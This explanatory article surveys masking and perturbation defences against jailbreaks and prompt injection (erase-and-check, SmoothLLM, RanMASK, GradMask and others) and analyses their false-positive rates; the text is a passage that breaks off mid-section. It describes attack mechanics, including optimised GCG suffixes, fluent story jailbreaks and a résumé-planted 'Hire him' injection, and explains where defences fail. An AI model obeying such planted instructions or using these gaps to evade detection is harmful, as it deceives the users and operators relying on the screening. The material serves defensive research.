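# Masking and perturbing prompts to detect attacks, and why it can raise false positives

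## How prompt detectors work and what masking adds

A prompt detector is a model or a rule that labels a prompt malicious or benign before a large language model acts on it. Developers put detectors in front of chatbots and automated agents because the main model's own safety training does not stop every attack. Attackers also write prompts that evade the detector, so researchers have proposed checking altered copies of each prompt too, with some words hidden, deleted or scrambled. An attack that depends on exact wording may stop working in the copies, while the detector should still label a harmless prompt benign. Avoiding false positives on harmless prompts is harder, because a sentence with missing words is unusual text, and many detectors give unusual text a high score for maliciousness.

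A program called a tokeniser cuts text into units called tokens, which language models and detectors then process. A common word is often a single token, while encoded or disguised strings break into more and shorter tokens. This happens so reliably that *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes the average number of characters per token as a test for such strings. Masking hides chosen tokens before classification, either by replacing them with a placeholder (written MASK below) or by deleting them. Perturbation is the broader term for any small change the defender makes, such as masking, swapping characters, paraphrasing, or adding noise to the text's numerical representation.

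A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks end with an optimised suffix, which is a machine-generated string added to the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "hilt thou ordinary the our tly". Fluent jailbreaks use ordinary language, such as a story in which a character answers every question without scruple. They work through their meaning, so they contain no odd tokens for a detector to find.

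Prompt injection is a different attack, in which somebody plants instructions in a prompt, or in a document the model retrieves, to override what the application or its user asked for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. It traces the weakness to developers who put their own instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, though the model enforces no boundary between the two. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a job applicant who plants a line in a résumé that makes a screening program answer "Hire him" whatever the résumé contains. Nothing in that line is harmful in itself, so a filter for dangerous topics would let it through.

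### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors give each prompt a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and flag the prompt when the score reaches a threshold. The detectors re-tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) have a default threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts.

Recall is the share of malicious prompts that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Judging a detector requires both. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports almost the same recall for two public detectors, 0.888 for ProtectAI's classifier and 0.900 for Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M. Their false-positive rates were 0.070 and 0.690, so Prompt-Guard-86M flagged most of the ordinary documentation and how-to text it received.

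Precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are malicious, depends on a third quantity, the share of attacks in the traffic. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its detector has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The detector flags 950 of the attacks. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 benign prompts, which makes 49,950 false alarms. Of 50,900 alarms in all, 950 are real, a precision of about 1.9%. In general, with attack share $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

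$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm without considering how rare the event it detects is. Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000 for systems that watch computer networks for intruders, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the mistake persists in the field. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured how the rarity of attacks affects detectors that read AI agents' tool calls instead of their prompts. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen non-attack about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of the traffic, its precision was 0.076, or roughly twelve false alarms for every true one. They also audited eleven published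 evaluations. In the test sets that mixed normal samples with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. Precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in a service where attacks are rare.

In the worked example, each additional percentage point of recall catches 10 more attacks, while each additional percentage point of false positives blocks 9,990 more harmless prompts. Perfect recall at the same 5% false-positive rate would raise precision only to 2.0%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 1% with recall unchanged would raise it to 8.7%. A defence that raises both recall and the false-positive rate by a few points is therefore not worthwhile in most traffic, unless missing an attack does vastly more harm than blocking a user.

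This is why a fair comparison of two detectors holds the false-positive rate fixed and compares their recall. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses false-positive limits of 1% and 5%. It sets the threshold on one sample of benign prompts and measures the false-positive rate on another, once with curated prompts and once with prompts from real users. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate but sets the threshold on the same benign prompts it uses for evaluation. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a deployment has to choose its threshold in advance. A threshold tuned on whole prompts may give a different false-positive rate on altered copies, so the defender has to tune it again with the alteration applied.

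### Where altered copies came from

Masking and perturbing text to detect attacks predates chatbots. In the 2010s researchers learned to flip the output of text classifiers, such as spam filters and sentiment models, with typos or synonyms that a human reader would barely notice. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a detector that looks for words an attacker has probably changed and restores them from context. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists later detectors: one from 2021 replaced rare words with frequent synonyms, one from 2022 masked the words that most influenced the classifier, and another from 2022 deleted each word in turn and recorded how the classifier's confidence changed. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreak suffixes with a method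 called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) likens to the earlier attacks on classifiers. Defenses against jailbreaks also drew on that earlier work. In July 2023 *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* had a language model repair masked text before classifying it. Later that year, Kumar and colleagues erased tokens (September), *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) randomly changed characters (October), and JailGuard compared the main model's answers (December).

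All of these methods assume that attacks are more sensitive to small changes than ordinary text is, a premise Zhu and colleagues explain for word-substitution attacks. The attacker searches for words that work together and, to preserve the meaning, often moves the text only just across the classifier's decision boundary, so removing one of those words may move it back. Ordinary text should tolerate small changes because the evidence for its label doesn't depend on a few optimised words. The assumption about attacks fits optimised suffixes well but fits fluent jailbreaks much less. False positives depend on whether ordinary text is as tolerant as these methods assume.

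### Four ways to use the copies

The harmless prompt "Please ignore the typo and translate the letter" can show how the methods differ. The scores below are invented, the threshold is 0.5, and each word counts as one token. Each successive copy of the prompt drops one more word from the end.

| Text the detector checks | Score |
|---|---|
| Please ignore the typo and translate the letter | 0.20 |
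| Please ignore the typo and translate the | 0.21 |
| Please ignore the typo and translate | 0.24 |
| Please ignore the typo and | 0.33 |
| Please ignore the typo | 0.30 |
| Please ignore the | 0.62 |

Under a flag-if-any rule, the detector blocks this prompt because one flagged copy is enough, and the last fragment resembles the opening of an injection ("Please ignore the previous instructions"). Kumar and colleagues use this rule in their erase-and-check procedure, which checks the full prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a set number, and checks each remainder. If an attacker has added a suffix no longer than that number, one of the remainders is the harmful request alone, which the detector has a good chance of flagging. However, each extra copy of a benign prompt is another opportunity for a false alarm.

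A majority rule uses the verdict that most copies receive. Five of the six texts in the table score below 0.5, so the translation request goes through. Methods that vote usually create their copies through random changes instead of trimming from one end. *RobustMask* (2025), a defence for search-ranking models, explains that if the attacker altered only a few words and the defender hides enough words at random, most copies will lack some of the altered words, and those that remain will rarely be enough to fool the model. Robey and colleagues vote on the main model's responses instead of a detector's labels. They send each damaged copy to the model, check whether each response is a successful jailbreak, and return a response from the majority. For the translation request, no copy would produce a jailbreak, so the user would not be blocked but would receive an answer to a garbled version of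 the prompt. Some of the harm from masking is then worse answers, which a false-positive rate does not measure.

Other defenses use an instability score, which measures how much the output changes when the input does, instead of verdicts on individual copies. JailGuard sends several variants of a prompt to the main model, converts the responses into vectors, and flags the prompt if any two responses diverge by more than a threshold. An attack that fails in every variant could escape this check because identical refusals don't diverge, so JailGuard also flags a prompt when all the responses contain refusal phrases. Instability scores can produce false positives on short benign prompts. If one variant hides the word "translate", the prompt no longer states a task, and the main model may reply with a question while its other replies contain a translation.

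RTD-Guard applies the same idea to a classifier with only two queries. A helper model picks the tokens that look most out of place, the defender masks them, and the instability score is the squared change in the classifier's confidence. Suppose the helper picks "ignore" and the detector's confidence that the letter prompt is benign rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The score is then $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. Whether that counts as an attack again depends on a threshold set beforehand.

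To avoid leaving gaps in the prompt, some methods have a model refill the hidden words. A masked language model, trained to guess missing words, might fill the gap in "Please ignore the MASK and translate the letter" with "mistakes" or "noise", and a detector can score the result as normal text. It might also guess "instructions", which makes the sentence look more like an injection than the original did. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues hide each word in turn and keep the model's best few guesses for each gap. The score is the share of refilled sentences whose label differs from the original's. Eight words with three guesses each make 24 sentences, so if only the "instructions" version changes the label, the score is 1/24, or about 0.04. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through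 Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), Ji, Hou and colleagues have the main model fill the gaps itself and then take the most common prediction. Above a masking rate of 60%, they delete the masks instead, because with so few words left the guesses may change what the sentence means.

### Masking in training

The methods described so far are applied when a prompt arrives, but masking can also be used during training, where it has different effects. Masked language models learn by guessing hidden tokens, typically 15% of a passage. *MASKER* (2020) hides keywords while a text classifier trains, so that the classifier relies more on the surrounding context and less on single words. Nothing has to be masked once training is over. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a detector, is trained with other perturbations. Its training data include 38,729 obfuscated rows, drawn from both harmful and safe text, with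 changes such as random capitals, inserted symbols and invisible characters. If only the attacks in the training data were obfuscated, obfuscation itself would become a good predictor of attack.

Kumar and colleagues mask at both stages. They fine-tuned one of their two detectors on fragments of safe prompts. That detector kept its accuracy on safe prompts as the number of copies grew, while an off-the-shelf language model used as a detector lost accuracy sooner. They think training on fragments probably explains the difference. A low false-positive rate under masking may therefore come from training, and may not carry over to a detector trained only on whole prompts.

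### Two questions

The case for testing altered copies of a prompt depends first on whether they raise recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Detecting more attacks at the same threshold is not enough to show this, because a defender could also detect more by lowering the threshold on the original prompt.

The other question is whether detectors flag benign text more often when it is altered or unusual. A method might hold its overall false-positive rate at 1% and still concentrate the false alarms on people who paste code, misspell words or write about computer security. Researchers use the term over-defence for flagging benign prompts because they superficially resemble attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) tests for it with harmless sentences built around trigger words, which are far more common in attack data than in ordinary requests. In *BELLS-O* (2026), every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged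 more than 25% of benign requests that were structured like jailbreaks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that extra training on such prompts nearly eliminated the false positives on curated examples but left most of them on prompts from outside sources. These results give reason to expect more false positives on masked text, which also looks odd on the surface. To measure the effect of masking itself, an experimenter has to score the same benign prompts with and without the mask.

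## What theory says about masking and false positives

Two of the methods described so far, erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, have mathematical guarantees, as does an earlier method in which a text classifier votes over randomly masked copies. All three guarantees concern text that an attacker has altered, and none limits false positives. Simple arithmetic shows how false positives grow with the number of copies, and why a majority rule doesn't always reduce them.

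### The erase-and-check guarantee

Suppose an attacker appends a suffix $S$ of $|S|$ tokens to a harmful request $P$, and the defender erases up to $d$ tokens from the end. If $|S|\le d$, one of the fragments is exactly $P$, so a detector that flags $P$ on its own also flags the attacked prompt under the flag-if-any rule. Kumar and colleagues state the result as an average over a set of harmful prompts:

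$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check flags } P+S]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{detector flags } P]\quad\text{whenever } |S|\le d.$$

Recall on attacked prompts is at least the detector's recall on the same prompts without the attack. The proof doesn't depend on what the suffix contains or how the attacker found it, so it also covers attack methods not yet invented. It still holds if the detector's answers to the same question vary between runs, as a language model's may. To compute the guaranteed recall, a defender only has to run the detector on harmful prompts with no attack added. Kumar and colleagues got 92% and 100% for their two detectors this way.

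The guarantee covers only the effect of the suffix. If a detector misses a plainly worded harmful request, erasing tokens does not guarantee that it will catch that request. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also points out this dependence on the detector.

The same argument works for attack tokens in other positions, but the number of copies grows quickly because the defender has to erase every possible block or subset of tokens. For a 50-token prompt and $d=20$, the defender checks 21 texts to cover suffixes, 811 to cover a block inserted at an unknown place, and more than 100 trillion to cover 20 tokens scattered anywhere. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a faster version that checks the full prompt and a random share of the fragments. It has no certificate, because the clean request may not be in the sample. With 30% of the fragments sampled, the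 clean request is included 30% of the time, and any detection above that rate depends on the detector also flagging other fragments.

### Each copy is another chance of a false alarm

The reasoning that shows erase-and-check preserves recall also applies to benign prompts. The full prompt is always among the texts checked, so erase-and-check flags every benign prompt that the detector would flag alone, plus any that contain a fragment the detector flags. At the same threshold, its false-positive rate is therefore at least as high as the detector's.

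How much higher it gets depends on how false alarms fall. Suppose the defender checks $n$ texts for each prompt and the detector wrongly flags each one with probability $p$. If these errors are independent, the overall false-positive rate is

$$F_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each of 20 texts has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Without independence, that chance can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$, where $p$ is the false alarm rate per text and $n$ is the number of texts. Here, that range is 2% to 40%. Under a majority rule, at least 11 of the 20 texts would have to raise false alarms, which has a chance of about 3 in 100 trillion if errors are independent.

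A defender could compensate by raising the detector's threshold. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 2% across 20 independent texts, the detector would need a rate of about 0.1% on each. The erase-and-check theorem still holds at the stricter threshold, but it guarantees only the detector's recall at that threshold, which may be much lower. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether erase-and-check raises recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Erase-and-check could easily raise recall against suffixes that make the detector miss harmful requests, but it may well lower recall on harmful requests without a suffix.

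The calculation also assumes that the detector is as reliable on fragments as on whole prompts. If the full prompt has a 2% chance of a false alarm and each of the 19 fragments has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independence, rises from 33% to 63%. To guard against this, Kumar and colleagues trained one detector on fragments and told the other, a general language model, to answer "not harmful" when a request is "too short and incomplete". That instruction doesn't weaken the theorem as long as the detector recognises complete harmful requests, because the proof uses only the fragment that equals $P$.

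### Why copies of one prompt are not independent

Neighbouring fragments differ by a single token, and the same detector scores both. Any word near the start of the prompt appears in almost all of them. In the earlier example, "Please ignore the typo and translate the letter", every fragment contains "ignore", so if that word inflates the score once, it probably does so repeatedly. A question about the weather may contain nothing that raises the score in any fragment, so false alarms should cluster on certain prompts.

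The table below shows the effect of clustering. Every row has 20 texts per prompt, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of all texts. The rows differ only in how those errors are distributed across prompts.

| How the false alarms fall | Flag-if-any rule | Majority rule (11 or more of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same prompt | 40% | 0% |
| Independently | 33% | practically 0% |
| 10% of prompts have a 20% chance in each text, the rest none | 9.9% | 0.006% |
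| 4% of prompts have a 50% chance in each text, the rest none | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 3.6% of prompts have false alarms in exactly 11 texts | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2% of prompts have false alarms in every text | 2% | 2% |

When false alarms cluster on the same prompts, the flag-if-any rule blocks fewer harmless prompts, since twenty false alarms on one prompt block only that prompt. The majority rule loses its advantage, because it cancels scattered errors but not systematic ones. In the fifth row it does worse than a single reading of each text, because it always blocks a prompt when just over half of the readings are wrong. Real detectors probably fall in the middle rows, though this is an inference from how the fragments overlap.

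It is hard to tell from published false-positive rates which row applies. When Kumar and colleagues erased every block of up to 10 tokens, their fine-tuned detector wrongly flagged 1.7% of 120 safe prompts. Those prompts averaged about 14 tokens, and erasing blocks from a 14-token prompt this way leaves 95 fragments to check. If errors were independent, an error rate of only about 0.02% per fragment would produce that figure. The overall rate is therefore consistent with a detector that made almost no mistakes on fragments or one whose mistakes clustered.

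A majority rule also loses much of the guarantee against attacks. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can certify suffixes of at most $d/2$ tokens. With $d=20$, that is 10 tokens, compared with 20 under the flag-if-any rule. The defender checks 21 texts and needs 11 flags. An 11-token suffix leaves some of its tokens in 11 of the texts, and if the detector misses all of those, the other 10 are too few for a majority. For the guarantee to cover a 10-token suffix, the detector has to flag the clean request and all ten of its shortened versions. The harmful requests in Kumar and colleagues' data average about 16 tokens, so the shortest version would have around six.

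### SmoothLLM's vote

In SmoothLLM, the vote is over the main model's responses. Robey and colleagues make $N$ randomly altered copies $Q_1,\dots,Q_N$ of a prompt and let $J(Q_j)$ equal 1 if the response to copy $j$ is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't. The vote is

$$V=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}J(Q_j)>\frac12,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so a tie counts in the defender's favour. If each copy breaks the attack with probability $\alpha$, the probability that the defence succeeds is

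$$\Pr[V=0]=\sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j},$$

where $j$ is the number of copies in which the attack still works. With 10 copies, the defence succeeds if at least 5 break the attack. If each copy has probability $\alpha=0.8$ of doing so, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time, but for $\alpha=0.3$ it succeeds only 15% of the time. Doubling the number of copies to 20 widens the gap to 99.9% and 5%. More copies therefore help only if most of them break the attack.

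The proof, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats, treats the copies as $N$ independent flips of a biased coin. Independence is a reasonable assumption here, unlike in erase-and-check, because the defender draws each copy at random after the prompt arrives. But $\alpha$ is defined for a single prompt, so putting an average over prompts into the formula can mislead. Suppose half of all attacks break in every copy and the other half break in 20% of copies. The average is 0.6, and with 10 copies the formula gives the defense an 83% success rate. The actual rate is about 52%, because attacks in the second half nearly always get through.

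To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is $k$-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. Let the prompt have $m$ characters, of which $s$ are in the suffix, and let the defender replace $M$ characters at random from an alphabet of $v$. Then

$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,s)}h_i\,c_i,\qquad h_i=\frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}},\qquad c_i=\sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom{i}{\ell}\Big(1-\frac1v\Big)^{\ell}v^{\ell-i}.$$

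Here $h_i$ is the chance that exactly $i$ of the $M$ replacements land in the suffix, and $c_i$ is the chance that at least $k$ of those really change the text, since a random replacement is occasionally the same character. (Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ in place of $\binom{s}{i}$, which looks like a misprint, because the chances would then not add up to 1. The version above follows Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*.)

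The attacked prompts that Robey and colleagues use for their calculations average 168 characters, including a 95-character suffix, and replacement characters come from an alphabet of 100. Suppose breaking the attack takes eight changes to the suffix. Replacing 10% of the prompt means 16 replacements, about nine of which land in the suffix, so $\alpha$ is about 0.78 and a defense using ten copies succeeds about 99% of the time. Replacing 5% means eight replacements, which would all have to land in the suffix, so $\alpha$ drops below 0.01 and the calculated success rate is practically zero.

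The sharp drop comes from the strict assumption that seven changes do nothing and eight always work. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found a gradual decline. For GCG suffixes against Llama 2, they fit the share of attacks that still succeed after $k$ random character replacements as $0.292e^{-0.376k}+0.013$, which falls below 5% at six changes and levels off at 1.3%. They replace the strict condition with one that lets an attack survive $k$ or more changes with probability up to $\varepsilon$, which multiplies the lower bound on $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. In the example with 16 replacements, $\varepsilon=0.05$ lowers the defense's success rate only from about 99% to about 98%. Both versions need a value of $k$ that the defender can't determine from an incoming prompt, so the certificate applies to a class of attacks and an operator can't use it to determine whether a particular prompt is safe.

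### Certifying a vote over masked copies

A certificate for a particular text is possible when the classifier votes on masked copies, as Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, show with a method called RanMASK. They train a classifier on text with randomly masked words. At test time they mask the input many times over, keeping $r$ of its $h$ words in each copy, and take the most common label. The attacker may replace up to $d$ words with anything, including misspellings. Zeng and colleagues first calculate the chance that a copy leaves at least one replaced word visible:

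$$\Delta=1-\binom{h-d}{r}\Big/\binom{h}{r}.$$

Let $p$ be the share of masked copies of the original text that receive the correct label, and let $\beta$ be that share among the copies in which at least one of the positions under attack is visible. The attack can't change the outcome of the vote if

$$p-\beta\Delta>\tfrac12 .$$

The left side is the probability that a copy hides every replaced word and also receives the correct label. The attack doesn't change these copies, so if they make up more than half of the total, the majority vote stays correct. Suppose a 40-word text has 90% of its words masked, leaving four visible, and 95% of the copies receive the correct label regardless of which words are hidden. If the attacker replaces five words, 57% of the copies hide all five, and $0.95\times0.57$ is about 0.54, so the label is safe. With six replacements, the product drops to 0.48 and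 the certificate fails.

This requirement is much stricter than the usual explanation of why masking works. *RobustMask* and Zeng and colleagues both argue that hiding some of the replaced words is usually enough to spoil an attack. That may be true in practice, but hiding only some of them doesn't count toward the proof's guarantee. Certifying robustness to even one replaced word requires a masking rate above 50%, because at 50% or below the word is visible in at least half of the copies.

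Zeng and colleagues report that one word is certified for typical sentences in a film-review dataset at masking rates of 20% to 50%, but their own condition rules this out. Their printed algorithm adds one to the count after each successful test, starting with the test for zero replaced words, so it seems to return one word too many. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, the headline results of five certified words for news articles and two for film reviews should be four and one.

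Heavy masking also lowers accuracy on text that nobody has attacked. On the news articles, accuracy falls from 96.2% at a masking rate of 40% to 91.1% at 90%. On the film reviews, it falls to 81.4% at 80%, and at 90% the classifier does no better than guessing, because a review's sentiment often depends on one or two words. Heavy masking would cause the same problem for a prompt whose harmful meaning depends on a single verb.

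The defender also can't check every possible mask, so it has to estimate $p$ from a sample of copies, using a lower confidence bound in place of the raw share. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, work out that even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to establish that most masked copies would receive the same label. If all $N$ copies agree, the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is $0.025^{1/N}$, which is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six. Five copies are too few because even a fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance, or 3.1%, of landing heads five times in a row, which is above the 2.5% that a two-sided test allows on each side. The chance of six heads in a row is 1 in 64, or 1.6%.

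Six copies are enough to show only that the majority vote on the text as received is not due to chance. In the 40-word example, certifying the result against five replaced words at the same confidence level would take 49 copies, even with a unanimous vote. Zeng and colleagues use 5,000 copies and a one-sided bound, which a unanimous vote can meet with as few as five copies. A service that runs seven or ten copies per prompt therefore has little basis for claiming this kind of certificate, even if its votes work well in practice.

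### How often a random mask touches the attack

Few defenders would mask 90% of a prompt that they want to understand, and lighter masks often miss. Take a 200-token prompt in which eight tokens carry the attack, and hide 10 tokens at random. The chance of hiding at least one of the eight is

$$1-\binom{192}{10}\Big/\binom{200}{10}\approx 0.34 .$$

The chance of hiding two or more attack tokens is about 5%. To hide at least one attack token in half of the copies, the defender has to hide 17 tokens in each copy. Raising that to 90% of the copies requires hiding 50 tokens, a quarter of the prompt.

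Suppose that hiding one attack token always exposes the attack, and that the defender makes ten copies of each prompt with 10 tokens hidden in each. Suppose also that each copy of a benign prompt has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm. If the defender blocks a prompt when any copy is flagged, they catch the attack 98.5% of the time but also block 18% of benign prompts. If they require five flags out of ten, they block practically no benign prompts but catch the attack 23% of the time. So with light masks, a defender who needs to catch the attack is pushed toward the rule with more false positives.

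Deliberately choosing which tokens to erase raises the hit rate. Kumar and colleagues describe a greedy variant of erase-and-check that repeatedly erases the token whose removal most increases the harmful score, and flags the prompt if the score ever crosses the threshold. They think a safe prompt is unlikely to be flagged. But the procedure also searches safe prompts for their most suspicious-looking fragments, so its false-positive rate depends on the highest score it finds rather than the score of a typical fragment.

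### Attacks and benign prompts outside the theorems

Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM assume that the attack sits in a part of the prompt that the defender can remove or damage. A fluent jailbreak may have no such part. If a story about a fictional chemist carries the harmful request in its plot, no deletion leaves a plainly worded request behind. The erase-and-check theorem then guarantees only that recall is no lower than the detector's recall on the story itself. SmoothLLM may change fewer characters than it takes to spoil the story, in which case $\alpha$ is zero under the strict assumption. Pratap and colleagues derived such predictions and tested them on ordinary-language jailbreaks. RanMASK's certificate covers replaced words but not added ones, and a jailbreak suffix can add more words than the request contains.

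The erase-and-check theorem applies even less well to prompt injection. Removing the suffix from a jailbreak exposes the harmful request, but removing a planted instruction from a résumé leaves an ordinary résumé, which the detector should label benign. The theorem's guarantee depends on the detector recognising the clean text as harmful, so it offers no protection here. The detector has to recognise the planted instruction directly, and masking may hide it.

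Most of these certificates don't cover benign prompts. Kumar and colleagues don't certify safe prompts against misclassification because, they argue, a user is unlikely to try to make a harmless request look harmful. They measure false positives instead. Robey and colleagues' success formula applies only to prompts that already jailbreak the model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say their certificate can quantify the trade-off with false positives, but their formula has no term for benign prompts. RanMASK's certificate works for any label, so it can protect a correct "benign" verdict from an attacker, but it can also certify that a false alarm is stable.

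The assumption that nobody would try to get a harmless prompt blocked is also weaker for text that a model retrieves than for text that a user types. Someone who wants to keep a rival's web page out of an assistant's answers might add a few suspicious words to it, for instance in a comment section. A flag-if-any rule would flag the whole page if just one fragment went over the threshold.

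## Experiments on text classifiers attacked by word substitution

Researchers first tested masking as a detector on classifiers that sort film reviews by sentiment or news articles by topic. The attacker takes a text that the classifier labels correctly and swaps words until the label changes. TextFooler, a widely used attack program, deletes words to find which ones influence the classifier most, then tries synonyms for those words. The defender has to detect the swap from the altered text alone.

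Two of the methods below, GradMask and Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), are detectors that flag suspicious texts. Defensive Dual Masking and MaskPure instead mask words so that the classifier gives the right label despite the attack. They don't flag texts, so their drawback is lower accuracy on clean text rather than false positives.

### GradMask

Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, start by letting the classifier label the text as usual. They then compute a gradient for each token, which measures how strongly the classifier's output would respond to a small change in that token's numerical representation. GradMask replaces the tokens with the largest gradients (between one and three of them in the experiments) with MASK and runs the classifier again. If $c$ is the original label, $f_c(x)$ the classifier's confidence in it and $m$ the masked text, the instability score is

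$$w=\big(f_c(x)-f_c(m)\big)^2 ,$$

the same score that RTD-Guard uses. Suppose masking lowers the confidence in an attacked review's wrong label from 0.80 to 0.20, and the confidence in a clean review's correct label from 0.97 to 0.90. The scores are 0.36 and 0.005, so almost any threshold separates them.

The table gives the percentage of clean texts that GradMask wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attacked texts. The classifier is RoBERTa, a language encoder with 124 million parameters, and each column gives results for one of four programs that attack it by substituting words.

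| Texts (average length in words) | BAE-R | A2T | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews (215) | 8.9 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| AG News articles (43) | 35.2 | 40.0 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences (20) | 61.7 | 52.4 | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| MNLI sentence pairs (30) | 73.5 | 65.5 | 55.4 | 65.5 |

GradMask was a large improvement on the baseline, a 2021 detector that replaces rare words with common synonyms, which wrongly flagged between 51% and 95% of clean texts in the same tests. But even GradMask's lowest false positive rate, 5.6%, is above the 5% that produced about 53 false alarms for every real one in the earlier worked example. The results are also slightly favorable to GradMask, because the number of masked tokens varies from test to test, and in all six cases where Moon and colleagues give results for one, two and three masks, their main table uses the number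 with the fewest false positives. For PWWS attacks on IMDb reviews, the table reports the 8.6% rate for three masks, compared with 14.3% for one.

On IMDb, GradMask's AUROC was 0.95 when the change in the classifier's confidence was squared and 0.71 when it wasn't. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so the unsquared version must have kept the sign of the change. The gap then implies that masking quite often raised the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. This is odd because the method relies on the idea that masking the attacker's words sharply lowers that confidence. Ranking tokens by gradient also misses many of those words. With RoBERTa, the five highest-ranked tokens included 72% of the altered ones in film reviews and 49% in news articles.

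### GPS and the shift in representation

GradMask looks only at the classifier's output. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure what masking does to the classifier's internal representation of the text. They average the vectors in its final layer into a single vector $e$, rank the words by gradient, and mask the top 20 one at a time. If $\tilde e_k$ is the vector with word $k$ masked, the word's sensitivity is

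$$s_k=1-\frac{e\cdot\tilde e_k}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert\tilde e_k\rVert},$$

which is 0 if the vector keeps its direction and grows as it turns away. A small neural network then reads the sensitivities and the gradient scores in word order and decides whether the text is an attack. Unlike GradMask, GPS needs labelled examples of attacked text to train this network.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDb and Yelp reviews and on AG News, with two encoders and three attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack (which uses a masked language model to propose substitutes) and DeepWordBug (which misspells words). Its accuracy averaged 88.5% over the 18 combinations and ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. All five results below 85% were for BERT-Attack. Another detector, which measures how steeply the classifier's loss rises around a text, beat GPS in all four tests of BERT-Attack on IMDb and Yelp.

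Tuck and Verma report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but no false-positive rate. If their test sets are half clean and half attacked, as their training sets are, an accuracy of 88.5% means the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 23%. If the two were equal, the false-positive rate would be 11.5%. GPS can also perform worse on attacks it was not trained on. A version trained on misspellings scored an F1 of 0.94 on misspellings but 0.65 on BERT-Attack.

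The most informative result comes from a control that masked words at random. Under gradient ranking, the average sensitivity was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for benign ones. Under random selection it was 0.026 and 0.013, nearly the same ratio. So attacked texts seem to react more to masking in general, and not only when the mask covers a word that the attacker changed. Random selection lowered average detection accuracy by 11 points, to 77.5%. But in the random version, the network that makes the decision also doesn't receive the gradient scores, so the drop doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing better words to mask.

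### Attacked texts and naturally ambiguous ones

Both detectors rely on attacked texts lying just across the classifier's decision boundary. But a lukewarm film review may be just as close to the boundary without any attack.

An example shows why this matters for GradMask. A two-label classifier typically converts a margin $z$ to a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose masking a word lowers the margin by 1 in every text. A review with a margin of 4 drops from a confidence of 0.982 to 0.953, and its score, the square of that drop, is 0.0009. A review with a margin of 0.5 drops from 0.622 to 0.378 and scores 0.060, about 70 times as much. It gets this score whether its margin is low because of an attack or because the critic was undecided.

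If closeness to the decision boundary is the only sign of an attack, a defender could skip the masking and flag every text that the classifier labels with low confidence. Moon and colleagues compared the two approaches for PWWS attacks on RoBERTa.

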